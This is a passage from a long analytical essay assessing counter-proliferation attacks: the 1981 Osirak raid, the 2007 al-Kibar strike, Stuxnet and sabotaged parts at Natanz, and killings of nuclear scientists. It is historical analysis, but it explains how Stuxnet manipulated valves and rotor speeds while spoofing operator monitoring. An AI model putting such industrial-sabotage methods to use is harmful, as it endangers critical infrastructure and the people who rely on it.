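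Defenders of the raid argue that without it, Iraq could have had a bomb before 1991. In the Los Angeles Times article *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*, published in September 1990, Israeli specialists said Osirak would by then have yielded enough plutonium for weapons. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argued that even a modest delay was enough, because it left Saddam without a bomb when he went to war over Kuwait, and after that war he never had another chance to build one. Tamsett regards Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 as proof that the raid succeeded. By his account, the raid forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for enrichment, which proved too difficult. Without the raid, he argues, Iraq could have spent the same money on secret plutonium reactors.

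Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian scholar who interviewed Jafar and other Iraqi scientists, agrees with part of this. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but also set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Just before the raid, she says, Iraq's nuclear effort lacked political direction and the necessary organization. She explains in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Osirak was meant to teach Iraqi scientists skills they would need if Iraq later acquired a better reactor outside safeguards.

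This gives the raid's defenders a better argument than the one they usually make. Osirak itself was too slow and too closely watched to produce a bomb, but it might have trained the people for a later plutonium program. Even if Saddam had pursued plutonium seriously, though, he would probably have had his first bomb at about the same time as he could have expected one from enrichment. Shortly before the raid, Iraq was discussing a much larger natural-uranium power reactor with Italy, but the CIA thought that Iraq was unlikely to complete it before the early 1990s. A secret reactor would hardly have been quicker, because Iraq's work on making heavy water had not gone beyond reading the literature and some preliminary laboratory measurements.

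I'm less convinced by Reiter's further argument that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even with a supply of plutonium. He reasons that Iraq had not solved the problems of designing one, since it had yet to master the explosive lenses that squeeze the core and the device that starts the chain reaction.

The Institute for Science and International Security reports that Iraq decided in 1988 to build weapons because it expected to have its own enriched uranium within a few years. If plutonium had been on its way in 1984, its weapon designers might well have started earlier.

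Richard Betts, an American political scientist, predicted in September 1981 that the raid would increase interest in nuclear weapons throughout the Arab world, and he returned to the subject in a 2006 essay, "The Osirak Fallacy". Even Feldman, whom Reiter cites on this point, later wrote that Saddam's commitment grew after the attack. A defender of the raid could accept this and still argue that the loss of the reactor mattered more.

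### What Saddam intended before 1981

The technical claims, about the reactor's output, the French presence and the state of Iraqi bomb design, hold whatever Saddam wanted. But the claim that the raid started the weapons program, and the reply that he would have pursued a bomb in secret anyway, both depend on his plans before 1981.

Saddam clearly wanted a bomb. Ramberg, citing research in captured Iraqi records, notes that Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. Hamza claims that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in defiance of the treaty. Imad Khadduri, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, maintains that the weapons program began only after the raid, but Reiter considers this claim an overstatement.

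Saddam's actions suggest that he wanted a bomb but had little plan for building one. He imprisoned two of his best nuclear scientists, started an expensive war with Iran, and relied on a reactor where many French technicians worked. The Iraqi testimony calls for some caution, though. Physics Today reported in 1992 that the Iraqis attributed their secret enrichment program to the Israeli bombing, an explanation that let them present a treaty violation as self-defense.

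If Saddam was already set on a bomb, the controls at Osirak would eventually have frustrated him, and he would probably have started a secret program even without the raid. In that case, the raid brought the program forward by perhaps a few years. If he was content to let the effort drift, the raid may have created the secret program. Either way, it is hard to see much delay. The raid most likely closed a slow route to plutonium and led to a faster, unsupervised program, though nobody can say how many years closer this brought Iraq to a bomb.

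### Why ending the program took a war and inspectors

The program Israel had provoked was much harder to bomb than Osirak. Saddam spread it over several sites, and Soviet intelligence reportedly taught the Iraqis to disguise buildings and hide their heat from surveillance. The Iraqis also learned to build walls that would blow out in an explosion, leaving the rest of the building standing so it could be repaired quickly. In 1991 the American-led coalition bombed Iraq for 43 days without destroying the program, partly because the coalition did not know where much of it was.

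The inspectors who arrived that spring did not know either. The IAEA had press speculation about secret work but no hard information, and relied on edited intelligence from governments. Iraq removed the electromagnetic equipment from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, hid it, and refused inspectors access to the hiding places. After a confrontation at Fallujah, Iraq issued a revised declaration on July 7, 1991, but still denied the purpose of Al Atheer, its center for developing and producing weapons, according to an IAEA report excerpted by FAS.

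Inspectors could keep coming back, which bombers could not do without another war. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997) counts 34 IAEA teams and 573 inspections between May 1991 and July 1997. The teams questioned scientists, compared documents and destroyed equipment on the spot. They had this authority only because Iraq had lost a war and accepted disarmament as a condition of the ceasefire. Even then, the IAEA learned of the crash program only in August 1995, after Kamel defected. The Iraqi government blamed him for withholding information and invited the agency to Baghdad to collect it.

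## Why did Syria not rebuild al-Kibar?

On September 6, 2007, Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. Syria buried the wreckage and denied that there had been a reactor, and no replacement has come to light in the nineteen years since. That makes al-Kibar the best example of an attack that ended a nuclear program. But civil war broke out in Syria only three and a half years after the raid, which may be too short a time to judge whether Syria would have rebuilt. Iraq had also made little progress three and a half years after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor.

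### Finding the reactor

Most of what is public about the discovery comes from the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), which unnamed American officials gave to reporters seven months after the raid. American intelligence had evidence that North Korean nuclear organizations had been in contact with senior Syrians since about 1997. By 2003 analysts thought the contacts were probably nuclear, but didn't know where any work was going on. In 2005 they learned of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region and found a large building near the Euphrates in satellite images. The images revealed very little about it. The outside was already complete, and they showed no sign of the cooling system, heavy ventilation or large power supply that a reactor needs.

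In the spring of 2007, the United States obtained dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building during construction. Officials would not say who took them. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images. The photographs showed a steel-lined concrete vessel with vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, arranged much like those at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. Both were gas-cooled graphite reactors designed to run on natural uranium. The building also had the same outline as the one at Yongbyon until the Syrians hid it behind thin outer walls and a false roof.

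According to the officials, only North Korea had built such reactors in the previous 35 years. A reporter objected that the design was an old British one that Syria could have found on its own. The officials pointed to other evidence, including a photograph taken in Syria of the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant with the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. Even so, at the time of the raid they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor. Their confidence rose afterward, when a senior North Korean delegation came to meet officials from the Syrian program.

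### Strong evidence of a reactor, weak evidence of a bomb

The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. They knew of no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar to extract the plutonium, and could not say where the fuel would come from. One official agreed with a reporter that the project made no sense without reprocessing. The officials had nothing to add when asked about work on a weapon design.

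They still believed that Syria had a weapons program, and by "low confidence" they meant that they had little direct evidence for it. They had inferred it by ruling out other uses for the reactor. No power lines left the building, the reactor was poorly suited to research, and they doubted that Syria would have accepted the cost and political risk for anything but a bomb.

The reactor's size fits that reasoning. The IAEA later estimated its power at 25 megawatts or more, about the same as Yongbyon's. At the yield per megawatt of the American production reactors at Hanford, it would have made about 18 grams of plutonium a day, or 8 kilograms in fifteen months of continuous operation. Osirak could in theory have made more, but al-Kibar had no French technicians or inspectors to hinder production.

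### Why Israel attacked and Bush did not

President George W. Bush's administration preferred to combine diplomacy with a threat of force to get Syria to dismantle or permanently disable the reactor. Israel regarded the reactor as a threat to its existence and wanted something more certain. According to the briefing, Israel did not ask for American approval, and the United States did not give any.

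The officials did not explain why Bush preferred diplomacy, but the weak evidence for a weapons program was probably a major reason. Four years earlier, the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. To bomb Syria, Bush would have had to cite a weapons program his own agencies could not document. One official said they had separated evidence from assessment so carefully because of "previous experience", presumably meaning Iraq.

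Israel also had less time than the American plan required. In early August 2007 the Syrians finished the pipeline and pump house that would bring cooling water from the Euphrates. After that, the reactor needed no more construction visible by satellite. The Americans thought it probably needed weeks or months of testing, but had to assume it could start at any time. Diplomacy would have meant telling Assad his secret was out while he was about to fuel the reactor. Once it was running, bombing it could have spread radioactive material, a risk that had also worried Begin in 1981.

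### The uses of silence

Israel did not claim the raid at first. Mother Jones described an Israeli news blackout, and World Israel News' *Syria built clandestine atomic reactor says Israeli nuclear chief* dates Israel's confirmation to 2018. The United States kept its evidence from the public until April 2008. An administration official said that if the reactor's existence and destruction had become public, Syria would have felt "great pressure to retaliate", creating a risk of regional war.

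The policy depended on Assad's cooperation, and he had good reasons to give it. Admitting the loss would have meant admitting to a secret reactor, which Syria was obliged to declare to the IAEA. It would also have forced him to choose between public humiliation and a war that Syria would probably lose. He avoided both by denying that a nuclear facility had existed, and Israel's silence made the denial easier to keep up. He could deny it only because the reactor was secret. A government whose well-known AI data center had just been bombed could hardly claim that nothing important had been there.

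Syria did not retaliate, but Israel's silence about the strike may not be the reason. Israel openly claimed the Osirak raid, and Iraq did not retaliate either, because it was fighting Iran. Syria was weaker than Israel regardless of what anyone announced. At most, the evidence suggests that silence removed one reason for a war that Assad already had reasons to avoid.

Secrecy also had the drawback of giving Syria time to clear the site before inspectors arrived. On October 10, 2007, the Syrians blew up what was left of the building, and by the end of the month they had buried it. The IAEA did not receive the American information until April 2008, and its inspectors first reached the site in June, long after Syria had removed much of the equipment. The United States also could not use the raid as a warning to others while it was secret. When American officials finally described the raid, they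 said they hoped disclosure would put pressure on North Korea and Iran as well as Syria. By then, The Washington Times (2008) reported, leading members of Congress were complaining about the administration's "veil of secrecy".

### What the inspectors found

The IAEA concluded in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Syria said it had been a missile-related military building, and that the pumps on the river supplied a civilian water-treatment plant about five kilometers away. The inspectors found that Syria had connected the pumps to that plant only after the raid. Syria also said the particles of processed uranium at the site came from Israeli missiles, but their shape and distribution made that unlikely. The IAEA could not assess three other locations allegedly linked to the reactor, because Syria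 would not let it in. In June 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council.

Little changed until the last months of Assad's rule. In 2024 inspectors took samples at the three related locations, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that the samples contained processed uranium. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and in June 2025 the new government promised the IAEA unrestricted access. *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site for 1st time* (Fayez and Dincel, 2026) reports that the agency returned to the bombed site in August 2026, for the first time since 2008. Excavation had begun by then, and it uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor.

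The larger discovery was at an undeclared storage site, which Syria disclosed to the agency in July 2026. Inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the contents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026). Inside were about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal. Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026) adds that 55 tons of it was in finished fuel rods and that Syria had made the reactor's fuel at its own plant. Inspectors also saw large quantities of graphite at another location, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

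These finds show where the fuel would come from, which American officials could not explain in 2008. They also partly answer the officials' other question, about reprocessing. The IAEA linked one of the three related locations to "planned reprocessing activities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). If that is right, the case for a weapons purpose is much stronger than at the time of the raid, although a planned plant is still far from a bomb. Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at making weapons material, but said that intentions "cannot be judged", according to Murphy's *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

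On September 9, 2026, the IAEA board ended its finding against Syria. The agency's cameras now monitor the uranium, which Syria intends to keep. Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* reports that Israel objects. Israeli officials also said their air force had bombed the entrances to a Syrian nuclear storage site, possibly the one that held this uranium, soon after Assad fell.

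### Why Iraq started again and Syria did not

| | Iraq after 1981 | Syria after 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign supplier | France, which declined to rebuild | North Korea, which stayed in contact |
| Domestic expertise | Perhaps 400 to 500 staff (a disputed figure) and several able physicists | One small research reactor, bought from China, and a plant for making fuel |
| Another route to a bomb | Uranium enrichment, by several methods | None found |
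| Secrecy before the raid | Declared reactor under inspection | Undeclared reactor, exposed by photographs |
| Time until a war crippled the state | Almost ten years | Three and a half years |

A fuel shortage does not explain why Syria did not rebuild al-Kibar, since it kept tons of natural uranium. Unlike Iran's enriched stock, this uranium was useless for a bomb without a reactor.

Syria's civil war began in the spring of 2011, so it cannot explain why Syria did nothing visible to rebuild in the three and a half years after the September 2007 strike. It is enough to explain the years that followed, because a government losing control of its territory was in no position to build a secret reactor. (A foreign war is less of an obstacle, since Iraq built up its enrichment program while fighting Iran.) Other causes are needed only for the period before the war, which was shorter than the roughly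 six years al-Kibar had taken to build.

Iraq's record shows how little those years may reveal. Two years after the Osirak raid, the CIA could see no weapons program in Iraq, although Saddam had already ordered one. An outsider would have concluded that the raid had worked, and the same mistake is possible with Syria. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Syria* series followed a suspected underground site at Qusayr for years, and in 2018 it called the public evidence inconclusive. Still, Syria probably never had a second program. The new government has little reason to protect Assad's secrets and has opened its sites to inspectors. They found no nuclear material or equipment at two further locations in August 2026, although Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* notes that they were still waiting for sample results.

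Syria also could not respond by moving its work out of inspectors' sight, the reaction that did most to make the Osirak raid backfire. Saddam's reactor had been open to inspectors, so after losing it he could hide the next attempt. Assad had hidden his from the start, but someone had still photographed the inside of the building, and he could not be sure that another secret reactor would be any safer.

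The effects of weak expertise and dependence on a supplier are much harder to tell apart, because Syria relied on North Korea for what it could not do itself. NTI's *Syria Nuclear Overview* describes decades of requests for help from China, Russia, Iran and others. Syria made its own fuel, but the North Korean in the photograph ran a fuel plant, so even that work may have depended on foreign advice. North Korea also remained a partner after the raid, cooperating with Syria on missiles and probably helping to assess the damage. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether Assad asked for another reactor, or whether North Korea would have sold him one.

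The evidence also cannot show whether Syria did not rebuild because of these weaknesses or because Assad chose not to. He may have wanted a new reactor but lacked the means, or he may have feared another raid or decided that one expensive failure was enough. He kept the fuel, perhaps because he hoped to start again, or perhaps only because 73 tons of incriminating metal is hard to dispose of. Syrian records from 2007 to 2011 might settle the question if they survived the war.

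The raid itself probably delayed any Syrian bomb. If the reactor had started in late 2007 and run well, its used fuel could have held enough plutonium for a bomb by early 2009, two years before the civil war. Syria would still have needed a reprocessing plant and a weapon, so no one can say when it might have had a bomb. But Israel had destroyed Syria's only known source of plutonium, and Syria had no known way to enrich uranium, the route Iraq had turned to.

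## How much time did Stuxnet and sabotaged supplies cost Iran?

Iran's program depended on thousands of centrifuges at Natanz rather than on a single reactor that an attacker could bomb, and for some fifteen years its opponents tried to break the centrifuges without starting a war. The computer worm Stuxnet, which *Superintelligence Strategy* takes as its model for covert sabotage, probably destroyed several hundred of them in 2009 and 2010 and cost Iran a few months of enrichment at most. Explosions and a power cut in 2020 and 2021 may have done more damage. Days after the power cut, Iran began enriching uranium closer to weapons grade than it had before.

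### How a cascade works, and why Iran's kept breaking

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the layout Iran used until 2012, a cascade of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. The machines in a stage share pipes. Fresh gas enters partway along the cascade. Each stage sends its slightly enriched gas forward to the next stage and its slightly depleted gas back to the previous one, so enriched uranium collects at one end of the cascade and depleted uranium at the other.

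The gas, uranium hexafluoride, has to be kept at near-vacuum pressure. If the pressure in a stage rises slightly, the cascade enriches less. If it rises further, more gas enters each centrifuge and presses harder on the wall of the rotor, the spinning tube where the separation happens. At room temperature, the gas turns solid at about a tenth of atmospheric pressure.

Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, was a copy of a European design from around 1970. A. Q. Khan, who ran a Pakistani smuggling network, had stolen the design and sold it. Langner calls it obsolete and estimates that in Iran it worked at best half as well as it should have. IR-1s broke all the time, and Iran put up with this because it could build them faster than they broke. The plant could run only because Iran improvised a system to protect it from these failures. When a machine began to vibrate, valves cut it off from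 its stage so that engineers could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running. Cutting off several machines in the same stage raised the pressure, so Iran added an exhaust valve to each stage to let gas out.

### Two ways to break a rotor

Researchers generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. The worm's older version attacked the protection system. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it was apparently active by late 2007 and secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in a module. Pressure would build up and strain the rotors. The code also took over the monitoring system, so the plant seemed to the operators to be working normally. By leaving the other 12 cascades alone, the attackers could damage many machines without breaking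 enough to arouse suspicion.

The version that spread in 2009 changed the rotors' speed instead. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that the wall of an IR-1 rotor should move at about 334 meters per second, and that Iran often ran its machines at 316 to reduce breakage. The worm raised the speed setting to 443, about as fast as the aluminum can stand. Stress in a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed, so going from 316 to 443 nearly doubles it. The attack lasted only fifteen minutes, and by the paper's figures the rotors would have reached between 415 and 433. That may still have been enough to break them, because a rotor shakes violently as it passes through certain speeds. About four weeks later, a second attack slowed the rotors for fifty minutes and then brought them back up. Both times, the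 worm disabled the alarms that would have warned the operators.

Langner finds the older version of Stuxnet about ten times as complex as the newer one and much stealthier. He speculates that by 2009 the attackers cared less about staying hidden than about trying out a new kind of weapon.

### What broke at Natanz

In November 2009, Iran had 8,692 IR-1 centrifuges installed at Natanz, the most it had had so far. Over the following months, UN surveillance cameras recorded workers hauling away crates of broken equipment. *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) reports that Iran dismantled more than a tenth of its centrifuges in six months and then brought in hundreds of new ones. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000.

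Most of the trouble was in module A26, the second of three that Iran was installing. The table shows how many cascades were in each state, based on IAEA reports that Albright and colleagues compiled.

| Date | A24: enriching | A26: enriching | A26: under vacuum, not enriching | A26: disconnected or otherwise out of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2009 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2, 2009 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
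| January 31, 2010 | 17 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 24, 2010 | 18 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| August 28, 2010 | 17 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The third module, A28, had between 14 and 18 cascades in place throughout, none of them enriching.

Stuxnet is the most likely cause. Its code includes a normal motor speed that almost exactly matches the IR-1's. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said a virus had reached the nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", which fits the dates. He claimed Iran had caught it before it did any harm, but President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

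But the evidence is circumstantial. Officials close to the IAEA said that as many as 10% of IR-1s could fail in an ordinary year, or about 870 machines at a plant this size. At that rate, roughly 200 to 450 of the thousand would have broken anyway over three to six months. A26 may also have contained a bad batch, although Albright and colleagues point out that this would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls the worm targets. Langner accepts that the problems in the 2009 inspection reports could, in theory, have had a different cause.

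The real losses could also have been larger. The staff were used to replacing broken machines quickly, so damage in the cascades that kept enriching might never have shown up in a quarterly report. Any rotors the older version of Stuxnet broke in 2007 and 2008 would have been hard to tell from those that broke on their own.

### Why estimates of the delay differ

The delay to enrichment depends on what Natanz would have produced without Stuxnet, and there are at least three reasonable ways to guess.

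One way to estimate the loss is to assume that the plant would have kept running at its level of June 2009. A26 then had 12 cascades enriching, and if A24 already had its full 18, the total was 30. The number fell to 23 or 24 for most of the next year. It recovered to about 29 by November 2010, when Iran was feeding uranium to about 1,000 more centrifuges than in August. Over those 17 months, an average of about five of the 30 cascades were not enriching, a loss of slightly less than three months' production. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) also estimates a setback of less than three months.

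The estimated loss is higher if Iran was about to run everything it had installed. Three full modules contain 54 cascades, so with only 24 enriching, Natanz would have lost almost seven months' production over a year. This figure seems to overstate the effect of the attacks, because module A28 had never enriched any uranium and may have stood idle for other reasons.

However, the plant's output did not fall below its earlier level. Albright and colleagues found that production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the machines in A26 were failing, and then held steady for months, though it was still far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) later reported that, after the damage, the plant also got more enriched uranium out of each kilogram it fed in than it had in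 the summer of 2009. The breakage may have removed the worst machines.

*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) goes further, arguing that the 2009 version was ineffective, badly timed and possibly a net benefit to Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), her reasons are that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran might not otherwise have noticed, and that Iran's centrifuge numbers and enrichment levels both rose after the worm was discovered. She is persuasive that Stuxnet did not stop the program's growth. The timing was also poor, since Iran had more than 4,000 installed centrifuges that were not enriching when the losses began, and destroying machines causes little delay when so many others are idle.

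The claim that Iran benefited overall is weaker. Iran was adding centrifuges quickly before the worm struck, and it began enriching to 20% in February 2010, months before an antivirus researcher's post that July drew public attention to Stuxnet. The growth would probably have happened anyway. Iran did gain a warning, without which a later attack might have done more damage.

The disputed loss looks small compared with Iran's enrichment over several years. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, an average of about 125 kilograms a month. At that rate, a three-month loss would come to some 370 kilograms, less than 5% of the 2013 stock. The Cato Institute also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who concluded that Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down" at best.

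None of these figures measures the net delay to a bomb. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on weapon design in 2003. If they were right, Iran was not building a bomb for Stuxnet to delay, and the lost months mattered only if Iran later resumed weapon design.

### What the attack cost

The Langner Group, Ralph Langner's security consultancy, at first thought that Stuxnet had been about as effective as an air strike. An Israeli official expected such a strike to delay Iran by two or three years. The consultancy guessed that the worm had cost about ten million dollars to develop, less than the price of one modern fighter jet. By 2013, Langner said the actual outcome was unclear.

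Estimates of the cost vary almost as much as estimates of the delay. A Dutch newspaper's reporting led to headlines about a billion dollars. Costin Raiu, a former research director at the security company Kaspersky, doubted that and suggested $20 million, according to a reader's comment on Cluley's *Stuxnet*. The difference may come down to what one counts. Slayton argues that the great expense was intelligence rather than code. To break centrifuges without the operators noticing, the attackers had to know how Iran controlled the pressure in its cascades, and engineers often pass such knowledge on to each other without writing it down. Getting it takes spies on the ground. The attackers then needed a way into the plant, whose control systems had no internet connection. Someone probably carried the worm in on a removable drive without knowing it. (The United States reportedly tried a similar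 worm on North Korea and failed because it could not get in.)

Slayton concludes that the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and a poor basis for general claims about cyberattacks. He is right that one case cannot establish how often sabotage is worthwhile. Slayton herself recognizes that comparing costs also does little to show whether this attack was worth making, because both sides valued Iran's program at far more than either spent.

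*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) concludes more broadly that cyberattacks slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. Stuxnet fits this well, because its makers had large intelligence services, while Iran was running old, fragile centrifuges on partly smuggled equipment.

### Corrupted parts

Iran's reliance on smuggling gave the attackers another way to sabotage its program. Iran could not openly buy many of the parts it needed. For example, governments control exports of the frequency converters that set the speed of centrifuge motors. Iran bought such parts through middlemen instead, and black-market buyers have trouble checking where a part has been and can hardly complain to the manufacturer.

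In the best-documented case, a foreign intelligence service reportedly tampered with power units that Iran had bought in Turkey. Albright and colleagues think these were frequency converters for the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, and say the damage was limited. Press accounts also say that faulty vacuum equipment was sold to Iran and Libya through the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who worked in Khan's network and secretly for the CIA.

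Nobody outside the intelligence services can say how much sabotaged parts delayed Iran's program. Albright and colleagues believe that the wider effort to disrupt Iran's purchases, which included sabotage and open measures such as export controls, slowed the centrifuge program significantly with little collateral damage. That is plausible, because one bad part can make a buyer doubt a whole shipment, and testing or replacing everything takes time even if nothing else is wrong. But the effect of sabotage can't be separated from that of ordinary export controls, which also forced Iran to keep changing suppliers.

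The two kinds of sabotage may even have interfered with each other. Stuxnet attacked only where it found enough frequency converters of two makes. Iran had ended up with several makes as it searched for suppliers, and Albright and colleagues suggest that this variety could have kept the worm from triggering in parts of the plant.

### Explosions and a power cut

The later attacks, which Iran blamed on Israel, were much less subtle. On July 2, 2020, an explosion and fire wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. In principle this was a better target than the centrifuges themselves, because a plant can replace broken ones only as fast as a workshop can assemble new ones.

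On April 11, 2021, the power failed at the enrichment plant. Initial reports said the site was unharmed, but Iranian officials later acknowledged damage to its centrifuges, according to The Intercept (2021). Albright told the outlet that cutting the power alone would have achieved little, because electricity is easy to restore. If the backup supply failed too, the rotors could not slow gradually, and the vibration would damage some of them or tear them apart. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* adds that the gas inside would have solidified, causing further problems.

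On June 23, 2021, drones attacked the Iran Centrifuge Technology Company near Karaj, west of Tehran. Horschig lists the attack as an alleged Israeli operation. It damaged IAEA cameras monitoring the production of centrifuge parts there. Iran took the cameras down and did not agree to replacements until December. Production later moved to Isfahan. The raid set back the workshop, but it also left inspectors unsure how many parts Iran had made in the meantime, and therefore how many centrifuges it might be able to install elsewhere.

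### How Iran adapted

Iran's fastest response was to raise its enrichment level. Two days after the April 2021 power cut, it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, and it began that same week. It could do this quickly because it was already enriching to 20%, and uranium at that level needs little more work to reach 60%. A few working cascades were enough, regardless of how many others the power cut had broken.

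Iran presented the decision as an answer to the sabotage, but it also had other motives. The United States had left the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's program three years earlier and reimposed sanctions. Talks on reviving the agreement had just opened in Vienna, and 60% uranium gave Iran leverage in them. Iran might well have taken this step later without the power cut, but the attack gave it an occasion. That week it began to accumulate the stock of 60% uranium that was so hard to account for after the bombing of June 2025. If the power cut brought this forward even slightly, the attack may have shortened Iran's path to a bomb overall, despite the delay from the broken centrifuges.

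The other changes took years. The main plant ran only IR-1s at the time of Stuxnet. Iran then developed and gradually installed stronger models, such as the IR-2m and the IR-6, which each enrich several times as much as an IR-1. A plant that uses them needs fewer machines and less space, so it is easier to hide. Iran also made more of its own equipment. Langner thinks Iran had already written the protection system's monitoring software itself, apparently because it wanted people it trusted to handle something so important. The worm still got in, since the software ran alongside German industrial controllers.

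Sabotage gets too much credit for some of this. Engineers would have wanted to replace the IR-1 in any case. The main hall at Natanz was underground from the start, and Iran was already building the enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom, before anyone discovered Stuxnet. Fear of air strikes explains both better than Stuxnet does. The link to sabotage is much clearer after the explosion of July 2020, when Iran announced that it would replace the wrecked assembly building with a new one in the mountains near Natanz.

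Iran also built up its own cyber forces. In 2012 a program that American officials attributed to Iran wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. The US Justice Department later charged seven Iranians over attacks that blocked the websites of American banks between 2011 and 2013. Stuxnet was probably one of several motives, since the United States was also tightening sanctions on Iran's banks and oil exports in those years.

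### Why it did not lead to war

Stuxnet also spread to computers far from Natanz. Albright and colleagues explain that the worm had to spread to have a good chance of getting onto a removable drive that someone would carry into the plant. It did little harm elsewhere because it attacked only when it found the right equipment. But it gave other governments a working example to study, and Albright and colleagues worried that hostile countries might use a modified version against American power grids. In *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (2013), Langner doubts the popular story that the worm escaped by accident and calls major parts of it wrong or incomplete.

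Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with open force. The worm killed nobody and left room for doubt about who had sent it, and Iran's leaders preferred to play down the damage. Assad had similar reasons for denying that he had lost a reactor. Lindsay offers another explanation, that states find cyberattacks most attractive when deterrence is already working. On this view, both sides wanted to avoid war, and Stuxnet was a way to do some damage without starting one. American officials reportedly also hoped Stuxnet would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran.

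This restraint ended over the next decade, as the sabotage became more violent and attackers killed several of Iran's nuclear scientists. Horschig warned before the 2025 war that repeated attacks could turn the covert conflict between Israel and Iran into an open one. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants that years of sabotage had failed to stop.

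## What did killing nuclear scientists achieve?

The killings of nuclear scientists before June 2025 probably didn't delay any bomb by much, and the best-known killing seems to have backfired. In November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons research. Days later, Iran's parliament voted to raise enrichment and restrict inspections. The effect of the June 2025 attacks is harder to judge. Israel killed eleven senior specialists in twelve days, and losing them may delay Iran a good deal if it tries to build an advanced weapon, but much less if it settles for a crude one.

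### The record

In the autumn of 1942 the physicists Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe suggested kidnapping Werner Heisenberg when he visited Switzerland. In December 1944 Moe Berg, who worked for American intelligence, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol and orders to put him out of action if the Germans seemed close to a bomb. Berg heard nothing alarming and let him live. *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (Tobey, 2012) calls such plots "products of desperation", which governments turn to when they see no diplomatic or military solution. An updated version of the essay (Tobey, 2020) quotes Bethe's later view that by 1944 the idea "made no sense". Germany had given up on a wartime bomb two years earlier, so killing Heisenberg would not have delayed one.

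Two political scientists writing for Gizmodo have collected nearly 100 instances of what they call "scientist targeting" between 1944 and 2025. The table lists the main ones since World War II.

| Date | Target | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–63 | Heinz Krug, a German supplier to Egypt's missile program, killed; Hans Kleinwächter, a German electronics expert, survived | The Israeli intelligence service Mossad, according to the historians Ian Black and Benny Morris |
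| June 1980 | Yahya al-Mashad, then leading Iraq's nuclear program, beaten to death in Paris | Unknown |
| January 2007 | Ardeshir Hassanpour, a physicist at Isfahan, reportedly dead of gas poisoning | Possibly nobody; it may have been an accident |
| 2010–11 | Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, Majid Shahriari and Darioush Rezaeinejad killed; Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani wounded | Iran variously blamed Israel, the United States and Britain, and all three denied it |
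| 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Allegedly Israel, but with less than full confidence |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Israel, by wide agreement |
| May 2022 | Ayoob Entezari and Kamran Aghamolaei, who fell ill and died | Unresolved; Horschig sees signs of Israeli involvement |
| June 2025 | Eleven senior scientists | Israel, which published their names |
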